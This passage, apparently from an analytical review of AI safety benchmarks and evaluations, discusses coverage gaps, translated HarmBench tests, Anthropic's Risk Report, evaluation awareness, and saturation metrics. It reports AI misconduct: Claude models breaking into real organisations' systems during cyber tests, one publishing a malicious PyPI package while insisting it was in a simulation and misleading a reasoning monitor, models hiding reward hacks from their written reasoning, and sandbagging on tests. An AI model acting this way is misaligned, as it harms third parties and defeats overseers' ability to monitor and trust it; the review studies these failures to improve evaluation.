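Other rows have similar problems. The capability with the most questions, 9,502, is handling several media, such as text and images. But 6,649 of those questions come from MMLU, which contains no images. A geometry question, for instance, describes its diagram in words. The row for misalignment with human intent has 813 questions, mostly from philosophy exams. They test knowledge of ethical theories, and a model could answer them all correctly while failing to do what its user wants.

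HLE's numbers also look odd. The judge labeled 1,852 HLE questions as testing hallucination and the same number as testing a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, which suggests that it gave both labels to the same questions. Prandi and colleagues credit HLE as the only benchmark that meaningfully tests for harmful use, but it is hard to see how a difficult exam question would reveal it.

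These weaknesses carry over when the researchers combine rows into the Code's four broad dangers:

| Danger | Reported coverage | Labels counted | Labels for the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 171,846 | 642 (manipulating or deceiving) |
| CBRN risks | 1.7% | 3,396 | 17 (CBRN capabilities) |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 1,595 | 31 (offensive cyber) |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 844 | 0 (evading oversight) |

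About 94% of the labels behind the 88.2% figure concern hallucination and bias. Prandi and colleagues conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping, which is generous given how the MMLU questions are counted. The labels give much less support to the claim that the benchmarks test whether a model can manipulate people.

The percentages in this table also have an unhelpful denominator, the number of questions in the collection. They show how the questions are distributed, but not how much of a danger the benchmarks test. Removing BBQ would raise the figure for loss of control from 0.4% to 0.6% without adding any tests. Adding a thousand excellent tests of loss of control would raise it by only about half a percentage point.

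Very small cells may contain nothing but labeling errors. Among the expert-labeled questions, 78% of the capability labels that Gemini assigned were correct. The collection is so large that wrongly applying a label to just one question in 10,000 would produce about 19 false entries in that label's row. The rows for autonomy, self-reasoning, power-seeking and CBRN capabilities all have fewer entries than that. Of the matrix's 68 filled cells, 21 contain ten questions or fewer.

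### What the zeros describe

Five rows are empty: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and harmful conflict between them. Prandi and colleagues argue that this finding would hold even with a fair amount of labeling error, and they are probably right. The judge found about three quarters of the capability labels that the experts had assigned, so it would be unlikely to miss every example of a common category. But a sample of 597 questions probably included none from the empty rows, so nobody could check how well the judge recognizes those categories.

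The choice of benchmarks limits the result more. MMLU makes up 59% of the questions, and most of the others also test knowledge or reasoning. The researchers began with 23 benchmarks that five large developers had mentioned in public documents, kept five, and added HLE. They left out coding and mathematics tests because they considered them to have little direct relevance to safety. They also left out SecureBio, a set of biosecurity tests that their table lists as used by both OpenAI and Anthropic. This selection partly explains why only 17 questions cover CBRN capabilities.

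Prandi and colleagues wanted to compare what the Code asks for with what developers commonly publish. They acknowledge that they did not try to show that no other safety benchmarks exist, and they note that companies also commission specialized tests, which are often confidential. The zeros are informative for this comparison, because a regulator cannot give credit for a test that nobody has disclosed. But the researchers also write that "we lack any standardized method" for detecting the missing capabilities, which does not follow from six benchmarks.

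RepliBench, also from 2025, is a counterexample. Its 86 tasks test whether a model can copy itself to other computers, including by stealing its own weights and obtaining computing power. It appears in a later survey, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which compares 40 agent safety benchmarks against a list of ten risks. Agents are AI systems that can use tools and act, for example by sending emails or running code.

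Six of the 40 have autonomy and control as a main subject:

- RepliBench tests self-replication.
- AgentMisalignment looks for avoiding oversight, resisting shutdown, hiding abilities and seeking power.
- SHADE-Arena asks agents to complete a harmful side task while appearing harmless to a monitor.
- PropensityBench measures whether a model would use dangerous tools if it had them.
- Scheming Propensity tests for self-preservation and the pursuit of extra resources.
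- Shutdown Resistance measures whether models interfere with attempts to turn them off.

Nine more benchmarks cover risks from several agents working together, including collusion, so at least three of the five rows that are empty in *Bench-2-CoP* have dedicated tests elsewhere. Automated AI research does not appear in the survey's descriptions of the six autonomy benchmarks, but this is also weak evidence that no tests exist. Li and colleagues excluded benchmarks that measure only how well agents perform tasks, and tests of research ability would probably be among them.

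### Many benchmarks, similar methods

Li and colleagues filled their matrix with judgments about whole benchmarks instead of counts of questions. A risk that a benchmark sets out to test gets a primary mark, and one that it only touches on gets a secondary mark. The number of benchmarks with a primary mark for each risk was:

| Risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
| Memory and stored state | 7 |
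| Autonomy and control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads) | 5 |
| Tool misuse | 5 |
| Carrying out harmful requests | 4 |
| Goal misalignment | 4 |
| Effects on the environment, including physical harm | 3 |
| Robustness | 0 |

By this measure, the benchmarks cover 90% of the risks. Seven benchmarks have a secondary mark for robustness, so counting partial coverage would raise the figure to 100%. Yet according to Li and colleagues, no benchmark is designed mainly to test whether an agent acts on hallucinated facts, compounds an early mistake over many steps, or behaves consistently when someone rephrases a request.

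The first author alone assigned the original marks. Three language models then reviewed them and suggested no corrections to 99.1% of the cells. Li and colleagues say this figure overstates the marks' reliability, because the models were given the existing marks, which could have influenced them. A second person coding the benchmarks without seeing those marks would have been a better check.

The survey's main warning is that a count of benchmarks can hide how similar they are. Thirty-four of the 40 run in sandboxes (isolated test environments), and 26 give the agent only a fixed, limited set of tools. Twenty-four measure safety but not usefulness, so they can't distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses everything. All six autonomy benchmarks run in sandboxes, and five of them don't measure usefulness. If their shared approach has a flaw, the six together may provide little more evidence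 than one.

A result can also depend heavily on the setup. In Scheming Propensity, removing one tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. Both results belong in the same cell of the matrix, and either would be enough to count that cell as tested.

A well-covered row may still omit an important threat. The six benchmarks devoted to memory all test deliberate attacks, such as planting false information where an agent will later retrieve it. None tests what happens when an agent runs out of room for text and summarizes its earlier instructions. The summary may drop a rule such as "confirm before acting", even with no attacker involved. Li and colleagues cite a real incident in which an agent lost a user's safety instructions this way and then took destructive actions. Listing "memory attacks" and "memory loss" as separate rows would have shown the gap.

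A good result on one risk also can't replace a missing test of another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, prompt injection and goal misalignment. Agreement between the benchmarks was 0.10, on a scale where 1 means that they all rank the models in the same order and four random rankings would average 0.25. Four benchmarks are too few to prove that the risks are unrelated, but the result doesn't support the idea of a general safety score that carries over from one risk to another.

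### Risks that nobody listed

A coverage matrix can show that a risk is untested only if someone has listed that risk. To examine how far benchmarks go beyond familiar risks, Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 benchmarks in their review by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it from evidence.

| Group | What the benchmarks look for | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Established risks with predetermined triggers | 170 | 81% |
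| Known unknowns | Anticipated risks, through a search for new ways to trigger them | 33 | 16% |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented in other research but neglected in safety testing | 5 | 2% |
| Unknown unknowns | Entirely unforeseen behavior | 2 | 1% |

A typical benchmark in the largest group gives a model a fixed set of *jailbreaks*, prompts known to get around its safety training. GPTFuzz, one of the 33, generates new variants instead. The group of five includes tests of *distribution shift*, in which a model performs worse on data unlike its training data. Machine learning researchers have studied this problem for years, but Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks rarely test for it.

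The two benchmarks in the last group used open-ended methods. In one, language models wrote the tests, and in the other, several models interacted. The unexpected results included *inverse scaling*, where larger models do worse, and herding among agents.

The 1% is less serious than it looks, because the last group could hardly be large. Benchmark designers must decide in advance what to measure, and an unforeseen behavior becomes a known one as soon as somebody discovers it. The count also weights small and large benchmarks equally and leaves out red-teaming that never became a benchmark. Still, it shows that more benchmarks of the usual kind will mostly add questions to existing rows.

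Only 72 benchmarks, 34% of the total, include an explicit statement of risks. Yu and colleagues give this figure while recommending that designers document blind spots such as data contamination, in which a model has already seen the test questions during training. The figure is therefore best read as the share of benchmarks whose designers disclose what the tests leave out.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that the harms omitted from safety benchmarks follow a pattern. Designers write most standard benchmarks in English, with American, British and broadly Western institutions in mind, so the harms the benchmarks miss should be concentrated in other languages and places. An automated attacker can search a benchmark's list of harms more thoroughly than a person can, but it cannot detect that a harm is missing from the list.

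Other fields have made the same mistake. When Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines in 1993, he found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation and human procedures. Hardly any involved breaking the banks' encryption, the problem academic cryptographers studied. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. The tests were sound for the people they included, but a 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

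To look for such a gap in a language model, Gaikwad took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and translated them by machine into five languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered them, and a small classifier, Llama-Guard-3-1B, judged whether each answer was safe. Gaikwad excluded 25 requests for copyrighted text, because the model could not write fluent Yoruba song lyrics whether or not it was willing to. That left 50 standard requests and 25 "contextual" ones, which come with background material:

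| Language | Unsafe, standard | Unsafe, contextual | Total out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Of the 375 non-English answers, 35 (9.3%) were unsafe, compared with none of the 75 in English. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about once in 770 experiments. That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from five translations of the same 75 requests. Comparing English with one language at a time avoids this problem and gives a probability of about 0.7% for Hindi and 3% for Tagalog, the language with the fewest unsafe answers, so the difference is unlikely to be just chance.

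The size of the difference is much less certain. For contextual requests in Yoruba, the rate is 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 43.4%. That estimate is based on six answers flagged as unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker has checked. Gaikwad compared two translation systems and found that removing the requests on which they disagreed changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. Gaikwad did not check the classifier in a similar way, and it would produce the entire gap if it wrongly flagged 9% of safe answers in the five languages. The unsafe answers were concentrated among the contextual requests, which is some evidence against uniform classifier error as the explanation, but the classifier may also have made more errors on those requests.

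Even if every label is right, the experiment supports only part of the argument. The results show that a test in English can't stand in for the same test in Hindi or Swahili, but they don't reveal a new kind of harm, because all of the requests came from an existing list. Translation also removes the slang, local references and euphemisms that Gaikwad expects to matter most.

Gaikwad's stronger claim, that an attacker working from the list will rarely find harms outside it, needs a different experiment, which the paper describes. An automated attacker restricted to an English-centered list and people from other places would both search for harms specific to those places. If the attacker found them at the same rate as the people did, the claim would be wrong.

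Developers might fill the gaps later by adding harms that users report. Gaikwad accepts that this helps and points out that the gap here is far smaller than the 79% jailbreak rate other researchers measured for GPT-4 in 2023. But incident databases rely mainly on English-language news, so the harms missing from the original list may also be the ones that the people updating it are least likely to hear about.

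### How Anthropic argues that its list is long enough

A developer that wants to claim low overall risk has to address the dangers it hasn't listed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses this directly. It considers three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The case on misalignment rests on eight claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

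The overall risk has two parts:

total risk = risk from listed pathways + risk from unlisted pathways

If a developer puts the first part at 1% and the second at 0.5%, better tests and safeguards for the listed pathways could lower the total to 0.5%, but no further. The conclusion that the second part is small depends on the seventh claim, which takes up about two of the report's 186 pages. The third claim, that unknown severe misalignment affecting the model's behavior generally is very unlikely, takes up about twelve.

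This division of space is fairly reasonable because a claim about the model itself can cover pathways that nobody has thought of. If a model has neither a tendency to cause serious harm nor a strong ability to act covertly, a pathway missing from the list matters much less. Anthropic makes both claims, which is a better strategy than trying to list every possible disaster. However, researchers establish what a model tends to do partly by testing it, and those tests also rely on lists of situations.

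For the claim about unknown general misalignment, Anthropic offers four lines of support and rates them separately:

| Evidence | How unlikely it makes the misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific processes used to train these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |
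| Overall claim | Very unlikely |

The overall claim is stronger than any single line of evidence supports, so it is justified only if each line adds something to the others. As an invented example, suppose the initial probability of hidden misalignment is 20% and a test misses it a quarter of the time. Passing the test lowers the probability to about 6%. Passing a second test with the same miss rate lowers it to about 1.5% if the tests fail independently, but it stays at about 6% if the second test misses exactly the cases the first missed. The case for "very unlikely" therefore depends on whether the four lines of evidence miss the same cases.

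Anthropic makes weaker claims about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, but it does not call such misalignment very unlikely. This is sensible, because tests can much more easily miss a tendency that appears in only a few situations. The company lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several lines of evidence at once.

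The report includes a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Anthropic also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an outside review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They had only the internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but not the underlying evidence. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after its feedback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. Those judgments are compatible, since a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it has gaps.

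METR had much better access for its review of the section on automated research, including extensive non-public data. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so the two organizations differed over how close the models had come to a danger that both had listed.

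Outside review can also change the report. METR examined the same section of Anthropic's February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version. When METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated.

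## Whether test results stand for behavior in use

A benchmark can address exactly the right risk and still give a poor idea of how often a model will fail once people use it. If a model passes 98% of a test, that figure describes the test's own prompts, under test conditions, as one grader judged the answers. Three things separate it from a rate in use:

- how often each situation occurs
- whether the model behaves the same way when researchers are testing it
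- whether the grader sees the failure

Suppose a test reports failures on 1% of its prompts. If the grader misses half of the failures, the model failed on 2%. If the model also fails twice as often when nobody is testing it, the rate on such prompts in use is 4%. If only one query in 1,000 is of this kind, about 4 queries in 100,000 will end in failure. The first two corrections raise the number and the third lowers it, so a reader can't tell from the 1% alone whether the model is safer or more dangerous than it looks.

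Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use the share of passes or failures as their main or only measure, typically without a confidence interval. They recommend calling this share an "observed frequency" or a "sample proportion" rather than a "probability", because readers may assume that a probability applies beyond the test.

### How often each situation occurs

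For the first problem, Yu and colleagues write their weighting by frequency as a formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a category. The earlier figures for Claude 3 Haiku on self-harm and hate belong to a set of four, with refusal rates from a safety benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The last two columns give the expected number of answered harmful requests per 100,000 queries, first as the paper prints it and then as the formula gives it:

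| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

Two of the printed values do not follow from the formula. The value for violence should be about 1.5 × 10⁻³ instead of 1.15 × 10⁻², and the value for sexual content about 9.0 × 10⁻³ instead of 1.2 × 10⁻³. These corrections make sexual content, not violence, the largest category. They also reduce the ratio of violence to hate, which Yu and colleagues discuss in their text, from about 160 to 22. Their general point still holds, because the largest recomputed value is about 800 times the smallest, while the refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%.

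Weighting by prevalence changes the average refusal rate much less than it changes how the expected failures are distributed across categories. The plain average of the four refusal rates is 90%, and the weighted average is 85%. But with weighting, sexual content accounts for 85% of expected failures (if no query belongs to two categories), which can't be inferred from its refusal rate alone.

The weighted figure still ignores severity. An average answer about self-harm would have to be about 820 times as harmful as one about sexual content for the two categories to contribute equal total harm. People would disagree about whether to accept such a ratio, and benchmarks offer little help in deciding. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels on principled grounds, such as earlier research or an industry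 standard.

The refusal rate and the prevalence also come from different sets of requests. Multiplying them gives the right answer only if the benchmark's prompts resemble what people ask within each category. Suppose that 95% of the real requests in some category are mild and the model answers half of them, while 5% are severe and it answers 1% of those. The model then answers about 48% of the category. A benchmark of only severe requests would give a rate of 1%, and the error would remain after multiplying by prevalence. Most of the answers left out would be to mild requests, so the benchmark might still be the better guide to serious harm, but it would be a bad estimate of how often the model answers.

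Prevalence also changes in response to the model. A user who meets a refusal may rephrase the request. If a model refuses 97.8% of the time and each attempt is independent, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 20% of the time. A model that becomes much better at some harmful task will attract more people who want help with it, and the WildChat figures can't be used to predict how many. Those figures come from users who agreed to have their conversations recorded, a condition that probably discouraged some of the people a safety researcher most wants to count.

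Test scores for agents have the same problem, and there is usually no prevalence estimate to correct it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Neon is 8.0%, an average over 25 scenarios. An agent that cheated in 8% of the runs of every scenario would get that score, and so would one that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The second agent's cheating rate in use could be almost anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how often users give it tasks like those two.

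### Whether the model behaves the same when tested

Even a test with a perfect mix of prompts can mislead if the model recognizes it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Among the main developments since January 2025, Bengio and colleagues list that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They also describe performance as "jagged", because leading systems succeed at hard tasks but fail at some that seem simpler. A model can therefore surprise people who extrapolate from its scores even if it doesn't distinguish tests from use.

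The effect on a measured rate is easy to work out:

measured rate = share aware × rate when aware + share unaware × rate when unaware

A hypothetical model fails 5% of the time when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does. If it recognizes 60% of the tests, researchers will measure a failure rate of 2%. If a later version recognizes 95% of them, they will measure 0.25%. The later version looks eight times as safe, although the two behave identically in use.

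A model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" under one heading in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The two are related because a model has no reason to hide an ability unless it suspects it is being tested. Developers can respond to this kind of uncertainty by adding safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies did so for models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

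Evaluation awareness is hard to measure because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text, offer one way to detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no true answers to check the translations against, so they tested whether the measure changed as expected. They found signs of evaluation awareness more often in test transcripts than in real traffic, and less often after they rewrote test inputs to be more realistic. They conclude that the method can identify awareness that a model does not state.

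That is probably right, but both results have a weaker explanation. The part of the system that writes the explanations starts out as a copy of the model it describes, so it might detect that a passage reads like a test and write that down even if the original model never used that fact. Recognizing a test matters for the test score only if it changes what the model does. To find out, researchers have to alter the recognition and see whether the behavior changes.

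Researchers can rewrite a test to be more realistic and use the change in results to estimate how often a model would fail if it never suspected it was being tested. Suppose that signs of awareness appear in 60% of runs on the original test and 20% on the rewritten one, and that the failure rate rises from 2% to 4%. Failures rose by 2 percentage points as awareness fell by 40, so eliminating the remaining 20 points of awareness should add 1 more point, for an estimated failure rate of 5%. This estimate is reliable only if the rewriting changed nothing else that affects failures and the tool used to detect awareness measures it correctly.

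Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests. A longer assessment by Anthropic in September added a fourth incident. In each case, the model's task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models therefore reached real systems in what was meant to be a simulation, and Anthropic could compare what they wrote about their surroundings with what they did.

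In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of add-on software for Python. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

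Anthropic first wrote that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It now considers that claim too strong, since it relied on what Claude said it believed, and attributes the behavior partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Counting how often a model says "this is a test" may therefore not be a reliable measure of evaluation awareness, because Claude made such statements when they were false and helped justify continuing.

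The other models reacted in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a full replica, and stopped as soon as it realized its mistake. But it continued the attack in most reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

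Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This is good evidence of improvement on this test. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If they would never do the same to a real system, the rate in use is close to zero. But models can be wrong about their surroundings, as Mythos 5 was when it also said that it was in a simulation. The 30% could therefore be badly off in either direction as an estimate of behavior on real systems, and Anthropic is cautious about it for this reason.

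None of Anthropic's earlier testing had predicted an incident this severe. Its system cards, which report on the testing of each new model, had described milder versions of biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude Fable 5, for instance, rationalized taking part in price-fixing in a business simulation, although it had previously called the practice unethical. The testers had therefore seen this kind of behavior, but not how severe it could become. They had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one, and says that building evaluations that represent a model's behavior in deployment is an open research problem.

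### Whether the grader sees the failure

A grader can only count the failures it detects:

visible failures = actual failures × share detected

If the number of visible failures falls, either the model has improved or its failures have become harder to see. Training can make failures harder to see without improving the model, because penalizing visible failures rewards both good behavior and concealment.

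Google has published a small but clear example. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyzes a training run that was not part of any production model. The run involved *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. Google used the run to estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. Over the course of training:

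- hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent
- features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more frequent
- the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

Someone who tracked only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have seen a great improvement. To see what probably happened, suppose there were 100 hacks in some period at the start, and that the number of hacks grew in line with the telltale features of the solutions:

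| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent | 11 | 46 |

Hacks that the model mentioned fell by about 10%, while those it didn't mention quadrupled. (The 61% drop is larger because it counts words, and a model can admit to a shortcut in fewer words.) The share of hacks that a reader of the reasoning could detect fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, so visible hacks would have to fall by more than 28% to indicate any real improvement.

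In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, though the comparison involves only two small runs. The 36.4% also depends on the other signs Google used to identify hacks. If the model took shortcuts that left no recognizable sign in its reasoning or solutions, the true silent share was higher.

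Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning, even without such pressure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at this, and that people didn't know this when it came out because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures it, did not yet exist. A model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily use that ability to hide anything, but finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning is weaker evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro than about other models.

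A monitor may also read everything and still misjudge it. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, and the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against cyber misuse would have blocked all three. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. Newer monitors that review the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, the worst of the three. Mythos 5 had not hidden its actions, but its insistence that everything was simulated led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Such a monitor would have reported fewer serious incidents because the model's reasoning was more biased.

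### What a scan of 481 million transcripts could detect

Anthropic's search for further incidents is probably the largest published attempt to find rare failures in a company's own records. It took place in three steps:

1. The company used an AI agent to find transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It scanned the resulting 141,000 or so and found three incidents.
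2. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's outside investigation, it came across a set that the first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January.
3. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude reviewed those.

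The last step turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic knew about all four before the large scan began, although Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the scan was needed to find them. The scan provided evidence that there were few or no others like them.

It is tempting to divide four by 481 million and call the result an incident rate. The same arithmetic works with other denominators:

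| Transcripts | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million in the large scan | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| 9.2 million flagged for review | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 141,000 in the first scan | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |

The first rate is about 2,600 times lower than the last, mainly because the model had no opportunity to attack anything real in most of the added transcripts. The Opus 4.7 incident comprised four test runs, so counting runs instead of incidents would bring the total to seven and nearly double the first rate. The most informative denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had an open connection and an exercise it couldn't solve within its scope. Those conditions led to the harm, and the rate among such runs could be high.

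We can't tell what share of Claude's activity the 481 million represents without knowing the total. The sources that Anthropic names are all records of testing and training: transcripts from its own red team, many non-cybersecurity evaluations, training environments, and logs of subagents (copies of a model that handle parts of a larger task). Even a complete scan of them would not show how often this kind of behavior occurs among customers, who ask for different things and use Claude with production safeguards running. Anthropic believes the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use because users don't normally instruct Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is a reasonable argument about how often the situation occurs, but it is based on knowledge of what users do rather than on the scan.

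The scan's first stage also looked for internet access, so it would miss a model that sabotaged code on an isolated machine or lied to a user about its work. The second stage relied on Claude's judgment of what Claude models had done. Such judgments can be wrong, as when Mythos 5 misled the monitor. The reviewer did, however, flag the Mythos 5 incident and the other three.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample for estimating how many a scan misses. If detections are independent, a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it set up the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

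The first scan missed one of the incidents because its list of 141,000 transcripts was incomplete, though it may have reviewed the transcripts on the list correctly. Even the larger total of four excludes a case from outside the company. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, which deliberately allowed internet access.

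## Saturated evaluations: what a score near the ceiling still shows

A test can resemble real use and have a reliable grader and still stop being informative, because every leading model gets nearly everything right. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* when two conditions hold:

- The scores of the best models are too close to tell apart statistically.
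- Those scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling.

A benchmark has *stagnated* if the scores are close together but well below the ceiling. If five models tie at 31%, a new kind of model may later score well above them, whereas a tie at 97% leaves little room for that.

The ceiling can be lower than 100% when a benchmark's checks reject correct answers. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, models try to fix real software bugs, and automatic checks grade the results. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions. Human performance also doesn't set the ceiling, because models can all beat the human score and still differ from one another.

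### The saturation index

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark and compare the gap between the first and the fifth with the noise in the test. They start from the standard error for a test with right and wrong answers, but replace the number of questions *n* with a smaller effective number:

effective questions = *n*^α, with α normally 0.5

The standard error of the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ is then

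SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) ÷ effective questions]

Dividing the gap by this error gives *R*, and *R* gives the index:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ SE

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the five models are exactly tied and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues label values below 0.01 "very low", up to 0.3 "low", up to 0.7 "moderate", up to 0.9 "high" and anything above that "very high".

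Suppose the best model scores 0.92 on a test with 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 0.90. The result depends almost entirely on α:

| α | Effective questions | SE of the gap | *R* | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.404 | 0.05 | 0.998 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 31.6 | 0.072 | 0.28 | 0.93 | Very high |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 1.56 | 0.09 | Low |

Ordinary statistics would use α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full count the largest ones would almost never look saturated. As a result, the index treats 1,000 questions as if they were 32. On a benchmark of that size, scores of 0.92 and 0.88 give an index of 0.75, or "high", although the gap is three ordinary standard errors. Some extra allowance is reasonable, since leaderboard scores also vary with prompts and software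 in ways that the sampling formula ignores, but nothing in the data shows that 0.5 is the right amount.

The "low" label also needs careful reading. Akhtar and colleagues count two models as statistically similar if the gap between their scores is under 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to any index above about 0.02, so most of the "low" range consists of ties. In the last row of the table, for example, saturation is "low", but the test can't reliably separate the two models.

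A more basic problem is that the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, because researchers rarely know a benchmark's true ceiling. The best model is then at the ceiling by definition, and so are the next four if they score within noise of it. The second condition in the definition therefore holds whenever the first does, and the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. If the five best models scored between 0.30 and 0.32 on 1,000 questions, the index would be 0.97, higher than for the models at 0.90 to 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading a tie at a low score as a solved task, so the index should be read alongside the scores.

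### What 60 benchmarks show

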